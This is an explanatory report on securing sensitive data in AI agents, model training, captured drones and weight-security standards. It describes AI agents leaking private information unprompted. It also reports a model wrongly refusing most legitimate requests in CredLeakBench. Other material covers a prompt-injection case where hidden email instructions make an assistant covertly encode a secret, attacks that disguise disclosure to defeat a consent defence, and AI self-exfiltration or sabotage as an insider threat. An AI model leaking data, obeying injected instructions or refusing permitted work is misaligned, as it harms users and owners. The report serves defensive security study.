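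Agents also leak when nobody is attacking them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, built from eight models and four kinds of agent software, on 936 office tasks. In one task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a candidate's background check in an update to a hiring manager. Leakage in a single run ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash with Google's software. Running each task five times raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points. The tasks never asked for the protected information, but the researchers worded them to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary office work. Agents were much better at protecting obvious secrets. On average, they leaked credit-card details 17.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for personal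 preferences.

Marking a document "confidential" does not reliably protect it from AI agents. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), 44 of the 1,182 test cases contained sensitive text with an explicit marking. Seven of the ten agents did worse on these cases, either disclosing more or collecting more information that the task didn't need. Forty-four cases are too few to show that markings make leaks worse, but an organisation can't depend on agents to respect them.

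*CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, found that they generally leaked more to colleagues than to outsiders, and more when writing to superiors than to subordinates. Senior staff should still see only what they need to know, so software has to enforce those limits.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent that logs in as its user inherits all of that user's access, and the logs can't show whether the person or the agent opened a file. An agent with its own identity leaves clearer logs. But if it serves many people, it needs broad access, and it may show one user a document that only another is allowed to read.

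It is safer to give the agent its own identity, record whom it is acting for, and let it open a file only if the user's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task all allow it. Suppose Ana can read projects A and B, the agent can read A, B and C, and Ana wants a report on A. The agent can then open only the files in A, because the task doesn't require B or C and Ana has no access to C.

The agent can carry this permission as a digital token that expires when the task ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems in which an agent can narrow a token before passing it to a helper agent but can't widen it. An agent with access to a project could give a helper a token for a single file, and the helper couldn't use it to open the project's other files.

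In some systems, the agent never holds the password for an outside service. A separate program keeps the password, checks each request and carries out the approved ones. This is a sensible precaution, because every model tested in *CredLeakBench* (2026) leaked sensitive information. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had a leak rate of 31.2% in the test's directed setting and 1.8% in its autonomous setting, but its rate of wrongly refusing legitimate requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

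The limits a user sets on an agent can be lost when one system passes permissions to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The credential is valid, so the mail service would let the agent send anything to anyone. To prevent this, the credential has to include the limits on recipient and content, or another program has to check them before the request reaches the mail service.

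Limits also have to apply to the whole task. If a user authorises one purchase and the agent gives each of two helpers permission to buy one item, they may buy two. Helpers can exceed a limit on how many records a task may export in the same way. A shared counter prevents this if each helper must reserve part of the allowance before acting.

As with encryption keys, revoking a credential or letting it expire stops only its future use. The agent may still have a document in its memory, another service may already be processing its request, and nobody can recall an email that has arrived.

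### Filtering documents before retrieval

Many workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's context. The software should check the user's permissions before adding a passage, because an instruction to keep the passage secret depends on the model's judgement.

Checking only the permissions of the person who asks isn't enough if someone else will read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft position paper (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), describes an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to Bob. Hidden instructions in Bob's email can make the assistant look up a confidential figure and encode it in a harmless-looking detail of the reply. Alice may approve the draft without noticing the leak, and a filter that searches for confidential text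 may also miss it.

Bhatt and colleagues would let a passage into the model's context only if every recipient of the reply may read it. Otherwise, the system must leave it out or get the user's explicit consent. For example, if Alice's assistant is writing to Bob, and Bob may read only 300 of the 1,000 documents Alice may read, the assistant can use only those 300 without asking her. Hidden instructions then can't extract passages from the other 700, because the model never receives them. But replies to outsiders will often lack useful background.

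This check treats each document separately, so it misses secrets that emerge only when documents are combined. An agent can combine them much faster than a curious employee can. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether agents could finish harmless tasks without disclosing a sensitive conclusion that could be drawn only by combining several sources. In one case, two models completed the task with the same evidence, but only one disclosed the conclusion unprompted.

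### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries that label over to anything the agent derives from it. *SPA* (2026) traces the approach to the Bell–LaPadula rules for secrecy and the Biba rules for integrity. The simplest version uses an older rule called the high-water mark, under which the agent's own label rises to match the highest label on any data it has read and never comes down.

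Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks an agent to email a supplier, who has no clearance, about the delivery date for some equipment. The agent opens an unclassified delivery schedule and a Secret plan for using the equipment.

| Action | Agent's label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the unclassified schedule | Unclassified | Allowed |
| Open the Secret plan | Secret | Allowed, since the analyst may read it |
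| Draft the email | Secret | Allowed, but the draft is Secret |
| Save the draft in a Secret folder | Secret | Allowed |
| Send the draft over a Secret network to a cleared colleague who needs it | Secret | Allowed |
| Send the draft to the supplier | Secret | Blocked |
| Add the delivery date to an unclassified calendar | Secret | Blocked |

The rule blocks the last two actions even if the agent took the date from the unclassified schedule, because the software can't rule out that the Secret plan influenced them. The rule would have allowed the email if the agent had sent it before opening the plan. The number of steps restricted therefore depends on when the agent opens a Secret file. In a ten-step task, opening one at step 3 leaves eight steps at Secret, while opening it at step 9 leaves two. An agent that keeps its memory also starts its next task at Secret.

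A label can list the people who may read a file instead of giving the file a rank. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a draft based on both. As an agent reads more files, the list of people who may read its drafts can shrink until nobody is left.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this gradual rise "label creep". They simulated teams of agents on tasks of 20 tool calls, without running a language model, and measured the share of calls made at the high label. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced that share, and so did letting agents communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with the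 best layout, because the coordinator picked up the label of whatever it passed on. Larger teams also had less label creep, but more connections to monitor. Even the best layout left many calls at the high label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that these systems also need a way to lower labels.

In the example, the analyst could release the draft after confirming that it contains nothing from the Secret plan. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests also using softer labels that estimate how much information from each source reached the output. These would block less legitimate work, but an estimate gives weaker protection than a strict rule.

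Information-flow control also depends on correct labels. A file wrongly marked Secret restricts everything an agent does after reading it, while an agent can send a secret wrongly marked unclassified anywhere. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) cites an official notice that describes high error rates and frequent over-classification in the US military's present system. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a small trial of AI-assisted labelling within six months. AI-assisted labelling could correct many mistakes but also make new ones faster.

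### What the checks stop and what they cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built at Microsoft that reduces label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the work. The software stores the data in a variable, a named container that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. In the email example, the agent could use a variable to copy the Secret plan into a Secret report and still be allowed to write to the supplier. If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, a second model with no tools can answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting.

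Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. 152 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks, but none succeeded against either agent when checks were on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
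| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every task category except travel, where the checks rarely interfered and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models may well lose less than the table shows. The experiment is better evidence about hijacking than about secrecy, because FIDES hid untrusted data rather than secret data. FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. If an agent emails the supplier only when the Secret plan contains a certain date, the email's arrival reveals something about the plan.

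A person can approve actions that the checks would block, but frequent requests bring back the problem of tired approvers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured what share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish with no human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. The paper's own agent, Prudentia, is given the labels and rules in advance so that it can plan around them, and it finished 59.1%.

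Prudentia can also prompt a user to vouch for a source once. For example, the user can approve an email that lists ten jobs instead of approving each job. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent option for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation. This distinction is sound, since an analyst who trusts the Secret plan's contents hasn't agreed to send them to a supplier.

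Another experiment shows why the checks belong outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that instructs the model to follow a strict consent procedure before it shares anything. The defence leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of protected items under the attacks its designers had found. New attacks disguised the disclosure as ordinary work, so the model didn't recognise that the procedure applied, and leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6%.

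An alternative called FlowSeal uses separate software to check every attempt to write or share data. Its leak rate was 0% to 3.3%, and it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. FlowSeal still uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. That model works apart from the agent's conversation, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it can make mistakes.

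### Secrets that a model has learned

Training spreads what a model learns from a document across its weights. An administrator can stop a user from opening the document, but can't separately block what the model learned from it. The whole model therefore tends to inherit the label of its most secret training data. If the data came from two restricted projects, users need access to both.

Bhatt and colleagues turn this into a strict rule that a user may access a model only if they may read every sensitive document used to train it. Suppose a company has 1,000 documents and 100 employees. All the employees may read 200 of the documents, 40 engineers may read another 400, and five of those engineers may also read the last 400.

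| Documents used for training | People who may use the model | Documents × people |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 600 | 40 | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 |

If nobody specifies who the model is for, the method searches for the combination with the highest product, which here is the model for engineers. Finding the best combination is very hard in general, so the method uses a shortcut that starts from the company's existing access lists. Microsoft has built a version into Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies train models on their own documents. Under the rule, an engineer who loses access to even one of the 600 documents must also lose access to the model, unless the company retrains it.

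Weaker protections can still let a model reveal confidential training data. A filter can block exact quotations but miss a paraphrase. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect a model, gives little protection to a business plan that appears in hundreds of documents. Strengthening it enough to hide the plan would make the model much less useful.

### The Pentagon's training plan

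In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models could already read such data to answer questions, but they didn't learn from it. Under the plan, a copy of the model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. The Pentagon intended to train models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well they performed.

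These precautions deal mainly with outsiders and company staff. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same report, relays a concern from Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, that a trained model could reveal an operative's name to someone in the military who lacks the clearance to know it. Locking down the data centre wouldn't prevent this. The Pentagon would have to restrict the model to people cleared for all its training data, or train several models on narrower collections.

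Since March the Pentagon has expanded its use of commercial models, but there is no public sign that it has started training them on classified data. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported agreements in May to use AI from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX on classified networks.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' models, after a dispute over contract terms. Government-tuned models had also reached GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Because the platform is for unclassified work, their arrival doesn't suggest that anyone has trained them on classified data. One official told Vincent that they couldn't build agents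 on the platform or connect it to their inbox. This restriction may not last, since the military was already teaching sailors to build agents in July.

### Serving users at several tiers

An organisation whose users have different permissions can train several models, keep secrets in documents that a shared model retrieves, or train one model to adjust its answers to each user.

| Approach | What keeps a secret from an unauthorised user | Main drawback |
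|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each tier | The model has never seen the secret | Many tiers and projects require many models |
| Retrieval without training | Software leaves the document out of the context | The model may understand the subject less well |
| One model that answers by tier | The model's trained behaviour, or a change to its internal signals | The secret remains in the weights |

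Separate models give the clearest protection. An organisation can reduce their cost by training small add-ons, called adapters, for one shared model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which has adapters for different access levels and loads the appropriate ones when a user asks a question. The shared model must be trained only on data that everyone may see, and the software that selects the adapters must be reliable. Keeping the adapters up to date for dozens of projects could still be a lot of work.

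Retrieval is easier to correct because if an official removes someone's access to a file, the next search can leave it out without any retraining. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* reports that suppliers already offer defence agencies retrieval systems that limit analysts to data for their own jobs. But Bhatt and colleagues argue that training gives a model a better grasp of a specialised field and shortens the text it must process for each question.

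Researchers have tried several ways to make one model's answers depend on the user's access tier. The 2025 study of role-aware models also describes sudoLLM, which adds a hidden signal to each question depending on who is asking. *Permit* (2026) found that different permissions produce distinguishable patterns in a model's internal activity, and adjusts that activity to steer the answer. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also adjusts internal activity, without further training, by moving risky activity towards patterns associated with permitted answers.

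These methods could reduce accidental disclosure among colleagues, but they are a poor basis for separating Secret from unclassified data. *Permit* acknowledges that controls can be too weak and leak information, or too strict and make the model refuse legitimate questions. Anyone who steals the weights gets everything the model has learned and can remove the steering.

For most organisations, the safest starting point is to train the shared model only on data that all its users may read and to supply more sensitive documents through filtered retrieval. If retrieval proves inadequate, a specialised group whose members all have the same access can have its own model.

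## Drones, vehicles and robots that can be captured

Protections for servers mostly depend on the owner controlling the building. A drone, car or delivery robot works where no guard is watching, and an opponent who picks one up can take it to a laboratory and spend years examining it. Before capture, its protections have to run on a small battery and keep working whenever hills or jammers break its radio links.

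Autonomy adds to the data on board, because the drone has to carry guidance software and sometimes maps and a list of targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, on small attack drones that steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Their hit rate rose from 10–20% to 70–80% because they no longer needed a stable radio link or a skilled pilot.

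### Control and video links

A remotely flown drone receives commands over one link and usually sends video over another. Protecting the commands matters more, since anyone who can forge them can steer the aircraft. Each command must also include a counter, or an opponent could record an encrypted "turn left" and resend it later.

American Predator drones in Iraq received encrypted commands but sent their video unencrypted. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (AFP, 2009) says insurgents watched the video using SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads. US forces found intercepted footage on a captured militant's laptop in July 2009, but no evidence that anyone had interfered with a flight. Encrypting the video would have hidden what the drones were filming, though an opponent could still have detected their radio signals.

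That December, a defence official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of". But three years later, engineers had done only 30 to 50% of the encryption work, according to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012).

In *Intercepting Predator Video*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier explained that the delay came from the difficulty of distributing keys. Pilots worked at American bases, where this was fairly easy, but the video had to reach soldiers and allies of several nationalities on many kinds of terminal, and anyone without the right key would see nothing. Schneier thought leaving the video unencrypted was almost certainly right, because random clips would rarely help an insurgent, but he conceded that he didn't have enough information for a full analysis.

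Some of Schneier's readers suggested copying satellite television's method. The drone would encrypt its video once, under a content key, and send a copy of that key encrypted for each authorised terminal. For 1,000 terminals, the encrypted copies would take up about 40 kilobytes. To cut off a captured terminal, the operator would change the content key and not encrypt a copy for that terminal. Another reader objected that coalition forces often use receivers that the operator doesn't know about and that can't transmit to register themselves, so this method would exclude them.

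### Encrypted storage and volatile keys

Encrypted storage is of little use if the captor finds the key on the same machine. A drone out of radio range can't request its key from a separate hardware module, as a server can, but ground crew can load a fresh key before launch. The drone keeps this key only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. Every machine should have its own key, so that capturing one doesn't give access to the data on the others.

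If a crash cuts the power, the key usually fades within seconds, although chilling the memory chips can preserve it for longer. The key remains in memory if the drone lands intact with its battery running. Even in normal use, a drone that briefly loses power in flight can't reopen its own maps.

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone that the CIA used for spying. The drone was apparently largely intact. In April 2012 a general in the Revolutionary Guard said Iran had cracked the drone's codes, according to PRI's *Iran says it 'cracked' codes of downed American stealth drone* (2012). In December the general said Iran had decoded all the drone's data, according to the Associated Press (2012). In February 2013 Iranian state television showed what it said was footage from the drone, including a runway in Afghanistan and an explosion.

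Nobody independently verified the footage, and the Pentagon said it couldn't confirm that it was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trumpeting technological strength, Iran releases video* (2013) notes that Iran had unveiled a "stealth fighter" that same week, which looked like a mock-up to many outside experts. American officials doubted that Iran could extract much from the drone, and the analyst Richard Aboulafia, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*, expected its mission systems to be too heavily encrypted to use. Even if the footage is genuine, it doesn't show that Iran broke a cipher, because the file may never have been encrypted or its key may have been on board.

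Accounts also differ on how Iran got the aircraft. American officials said it malfunctioned, but an Iranian scientist said Iran had fed false positions to the aircraft's satellite navigation until it landed in the wrong place. Encrypting the control link wouldn't prevent that, because navigation signals arrive separately and need their own authentication.

The strongest evidence is for the loss of the RQ-170's design, which data encryption could not have protected. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that an Israeli general called a copy of the RQ-170. Tal Inbar, an Israeli analyst quoted in C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*, said Iran had made two copies of the American aircraft, but he wasn't sure which model had entered Israel.

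### Tamper sensors and erasure

A machine may land with its power on, so designers add zeroisation, the deliberate erasure of keys. Overwriting 256 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes about eight and a half minutes, but overwriting a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second. The machine must also clear its working memory, which holds data it has already decrypted.

Tamper sensors can start the erasure. They include switches on the casing, light detectors inside it, and a fine wire mesh that breaks if someone drills through. A small separate battery keeps them working when the main battery fails. Deciding which events should trigger erasure is harder than building the sensors.

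| Trigger | When it helps | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | The aircraft is falling but still in contact | A jammer blocks the command |
| Long silence from the operator | An opponent has jammed and captured the machine | Jamming interrupts an ordinary flight |
| Hard impact | The machine crashes | The opponent lands it gently |
| Opened casing | Someone dismantles it | The sensor battery is dead, or a mechanic forgets to disarm it |
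| Timer set at launch | The machine fails to return | The opponent reaches it before the time is up |

Suppose that each month a force loses 20 drones to capture, and jamming cuts the link for more than five minutes on 100 other flights. A rule that erases the keys after five minutes without contact would disrupt five missions for every captured drone whose data it protects. Requiring two signs, such as lost contact and a loss of height, would reduce the false alarms but miss some captures.

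Operators reportedly wiped an American MQ-9 drone remotely over the Black Sea in March 2023, after a Russian fighter struck its propeller. European Security & Defence's *Tensions raised in Black Sea region after downing of US MQ-9* (2023) relays a CNN report, based on two US officials, that the operators erased the drone's sensitive software as it descended. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, confirmed only "mitigating measures", but was quite confident that "whatever was of value is no longer of value", according to the transcript in Rev's *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing* (2023). Outsiders had no way to check, because the wreck lay under 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water. A remote wipe also needs a working link, which operators might lose to jamming over a battlefield.

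### Carrying less data

The most reliable protection is to keep data off the machine. PRI reports that the RQ-170 had technology to minimise the intelligence on board. A delivery robot can delete its footage as soon as it has navigated past an obstacle.

Leaving data out can reveal a drone's destination, however. Suppose a drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. For a 100-kilometre flight, a strip two kilometres wide covers 200 square kilometres, only 2% of a map that is 100 kilometres on each side. But the strip ends at the target, and the drone gets lost if the wind pushes it more than a kilometre off course. A larger map hides the destination. There are also limits to what can be left out, since a weapon that picks its own targets has to carry the software that recognises them.

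### What Ukraine found in Russian drones

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian officials believe no human chose the final aim point. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they sent no radio signals. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. An operator apparently programmed a general target, and the software then looked for something specific to hit, such as propane tanks.

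The minicomputer's data wasn't encrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it used for navigation and, from its code, what kinds of objects the drone was meant to attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead of reaching its aim point, and exploded near people sheltering below.

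Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. The reporters photographed modules in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The hardware is therefore better established than the contents of the code.

Encryption could have hidden the images and target types once the battery died, if the key had been kept only in memory that needs power. The drone had no antenna to receive an erase command, so it would have needed a timer or tamper sensors to trigger erasure before then. Neither encryption nor erasure would have hidden the hardware. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence report that lists nearly 100 non-Russian parts in another type of drone. Twelve of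 the parts had date codes, and seven of those were from 2026, which suggests that Russia was still getting new Western components despite sanctions.

Encryption on a captured drone can be useful even if it is eventually broken. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution estimate that a countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three, as The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) reports. Encryption that delayed the researchers by a few more months could hold until the drone version it protected had been replaced.

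But the unencrypted module is also among the best evidence of how the three civilians died. If Russia had protected the module well, investigators could still have inferred that the drone had no pilot, but not what its software was designed to detect. The code shows only what the drone could attack. Investigators would need a record of that flight to learn what target the drone had selected when it hit the building.

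### Event recorders for machines that decide

Aircraft and cars already carry event recorders. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes them as rugged units that store time-stamped data and overwrite the oldest entries. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

The paper proposes an equivalent for robots, called an ethical black box, that would record what the sensors detected, what the motors did, and the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of internal states would let an investigator discover exactly why a robot decided wrongly. This is optimistic for a neural network, whose internal numbers are hard to interpret. A simpler log of the label and confidence score the AI gave each object could still show that a drone had mistaken a water heater for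 a propane tank.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafted an open standard for robot data recorders. A later test, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), staged an accident with a volunteer in a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the people involved and comparing their accounts with the log. Nobody was trying to steal the log, so the test offers little evidence about weapons that could be captured. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommends compulsory logging and a registered legal custodian for every autonomous machine, lethal or not.

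A machine's own records can't include some of the facts investigators need, such as what its operator intended. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives a sample log for a small drone in which the pilot's wish to go left appears beside the resulting commands, but a technical system can't record the wish. For an autonomous weapon, investigators would need a separate record of what its crew intended it to attack.

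### Keeping the record from the captor

A drone that logged ten decisions a second at 200 bytes each, plus one 50-kilobyte image a second, would produce about 187 megabytes an hour. Its designers could transmit the log during flight, store it in a hardened recorder, or encrypt it so that the drone can't read it back.

A radio link of 100 kilobits per second could carry the decisions, which need 16, but not the images, which need 400. The MQ-9 shows the value of sending data early. Two days after the collision, U.S. European Command's *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage* (2023) showed the Russian fighters approaching, although the aircraft was at the bottom of the sea. The command had edited the video for length, so the public saw what the operator chose to release. Militaries object that transmissions can reveal a drone's position. Jamming may also cut off the last few seconds, which investigators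 need most. The Zaporizhzhia drones transmitted nothing, which avoided both problems.

A hardened recorder needs no data link, and it can be kept separate from the storage that the machine erases on capture. This suits large aircraft and ground vehicles, which their owners often recover. On a cheap attack drone, a recorder would add weight and cost and would have to survive the drone's own warhead. Commanders also have good reason to fear that an opponent could learn from a captured recorder how the weapon picks targets and what fools it.

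Encryption can remove most of that fear. The drone can protect its log as backup software does, by locking the data keys with a public key whose private half stays at home. Every ten seconds, it switches to a new data key and erases its readable copy of the old one, so a captor who seizes the drone's memory can read at most the current ten seconds. With ML-KEM-1024, the locked keys add about 0.6 megabytes an hour. On capture, the drone can erase all its other keys and keep the log, so it doesn't have to destroy evidence to protect its secrets.

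Armed forces can still object that the captor may keep the encrypted log for decades and steal the private key later. Changing the key pair for each mission would limit how much a stolen key exposes. Armed forces may also dislike having a record that a court could order them to open. The bigger difficulty for investigators is that after a capture, the captor has the log and the other side has the key, so nobody can read the log unless the two cooperate, perhaps through a neutral body.

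For machines that usually come back, the best choice seems to be an encrypted log in a hardened recorder, with copies sent home when the link allows. One-way attack drones need something cheaper. Before launch, their crews can record which software version, target types and map they loaded, and who approved the mission. This adds no weight and needs no radio. It wouldn't show what the drone selected in its last seconds, but investigators could run the same software on images of the scene to see what it selects. An opponent would gain a lot by stealing the whole archive of these records, so the force would have to encrypt it and keep it away from the launch site.

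## Checking whether the protection works

Protection looks the same from outside whether or not it works. Anyone who hears that an AI system has strong protection, for example from a supplier who says its model is "AES-256 encrypted", should ask which attacker it would stop, which data it covers and in which state (stored, in transit or in use), who holds the keys, and who tested the protection.

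| Question | What the buyer learns from the claim | An answer the buyer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacker? | Only that guessing the key won't work | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and one dishonest employee |
| Which data? | The model, but perhaps not every copy | All copies of the weights, including backups and test versions |
| Which state? | Probably storage | Storage and transit, but not the memory of servers running the model |
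| Who holds the keys? | Nothing | A hardware module, with two named custodians approving any export |
| Who tested it? | Nothing | An outside team, last March, starting with an ordinary employee's login |

The supplier's claim would be true even if the key were in a text file next to the weights.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

To work out which attackers a defence might stop, a buyer can start with RAND's 2024 report setting out its security levels. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get hold of the weights, and estimates how likely each of five classes of attacker is to succeed with each one. The table gives an example from each group of vectors and adds how encrypting the stored weights would affect it.

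| Group of attacks | Example | Effect of encrypting stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in a server | None once the server has decrypted the weights |
| Using existing credentials | Tricking an engineer into revealing a password | None if that login can request the key |
| Undermining access control | Using a backdoor in a security product | None if the backdoor exposes keys |
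| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | Helps only if someone encrypted that copy too |
| AI-specific attacks | Training an imitation on the model's outputs | None |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | Tapping a cable | None, because this needs encryption in transit |
| Physical access | Stealing a disk | Stops the theft if the key is elsewhere |
| Supply chain | Tampering with a supplier's software | None if the software runs where the weights are readable |
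| Human intelligence | Bribing or planting an employee | None if the employee has access |

RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. To estimate the chances of success, experts gave initial scores, commented on a draft and debated the results at workshops. The published scores are rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so some scores may reflect the judgement of a few people. Fourteen of the 32 interviewees worked for frontier AI companies, which gave them inside knowledge but also a stake in the findings.

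Each score covers one vector, but an attacker can try several. If an attacker tried all 38 vectors, with an independent 5% chance of success on each, at least one attempt would succeed 86% of the time. Real attacks aren't independent, and few attackers would try everything, but blocking one vector is still very little evidence that a supplier's protection works.

The RAND framework also covers only theft of the weights, so a company could truthfully claim a high RAND level while a saboteur poisons its training data or an intruder reads its customers' conversations.

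### The SL3 controls and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 levels were broad benchmarks, which made it hard to determine whether a company had reached one. The 262 controls for SL3 that RAND published on 25 August 2026 are more specific. RAND adapted them from NIST's general catalogue, which many organisations already use. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and one control can help against several vectors.

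RAND expects the work to take six to 12 months, so a company that started on publication day would finish between February and August 2027. The share of controls in place is a poor measure of progress, because a company could have 250 of the 262 (95%) and still lack the one that stops an administrator from copying the weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on the same NIST catalogue but assumes a much stronger attacker, with skills years ahead of published research and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is mainly for AI companies close to automating their own research, whose models might be worth more for developing successor models than for serving customers.

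It also protects research, software, the data that enters the system and the outputs that leave it, as well as the weights. It aims to prevent sabotage and outages as well as theft. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the system or sabotage research as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of choosing to. Its draft therefore begins with work that takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. A company that waits until it needs SL5 to start this work will not finish in time.

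The draft standard borrows the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence material, but lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. This weakens the standard as a check, because an outside inspector would have less reason to overlook an expensive fault.

### Turning a control into a test

Controls are often worded so loosely that people could reasonably disagree about whether a company meets them. An assessor therefore has to decide in advance what should happen, under what conditions, and which result counts as a failure. The SL5 draft's outgoing data limit and its dual-authorisation rule show how this might work.

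The physical limit on data leaving a weight enclave, the isolated zone that holds the weights, must hold even if other defences fail. Suppose the company sets it at 1 megabit per second, or 450 megabytes an hour. The assessor creates a large dummy file of random data, which compression can't shrink, and takes full administrator control of the machines inside. The assessor then sends the file out through every connection at once for an hour. The limit fails the test if more than 450 megabytes arrive.

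The assessor should repeat the test after a restart and after trying to raise the limit from inside, because a setting that an intruder can change is not a physical limit. Someone also has to search the building for connections missing from the network plan, because a forgotten maintenance line would defeat the control without affecting the test result.

For dual authorisation, the assessor can request a copy of some dummy weights with only one approval and check that the system refuses. A tougher test tries the ways that people get round such rules:

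- The requester approves the request from a second account.
- The requester gets approval for one file and then substitutes another.
- An administrator switches the rule off.
- The approval server crashes while a request is waiting.

The system passes if it refuses the copy in all these cases and also grants a properly approved request. Without the second condition, a system that refused every request would pass.

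It takes longer to find out whether the approvers pay attention. The assessor can plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many the approvers accept. If they accept a fraction p of bad requests, the chance that they reject all n planted ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Approvers who accept 14% of bad requests would still reject all of 20 planted ones about 5% of the time, so a perfect score gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 planted requests, all rejected, and few teams would tolerate that many.

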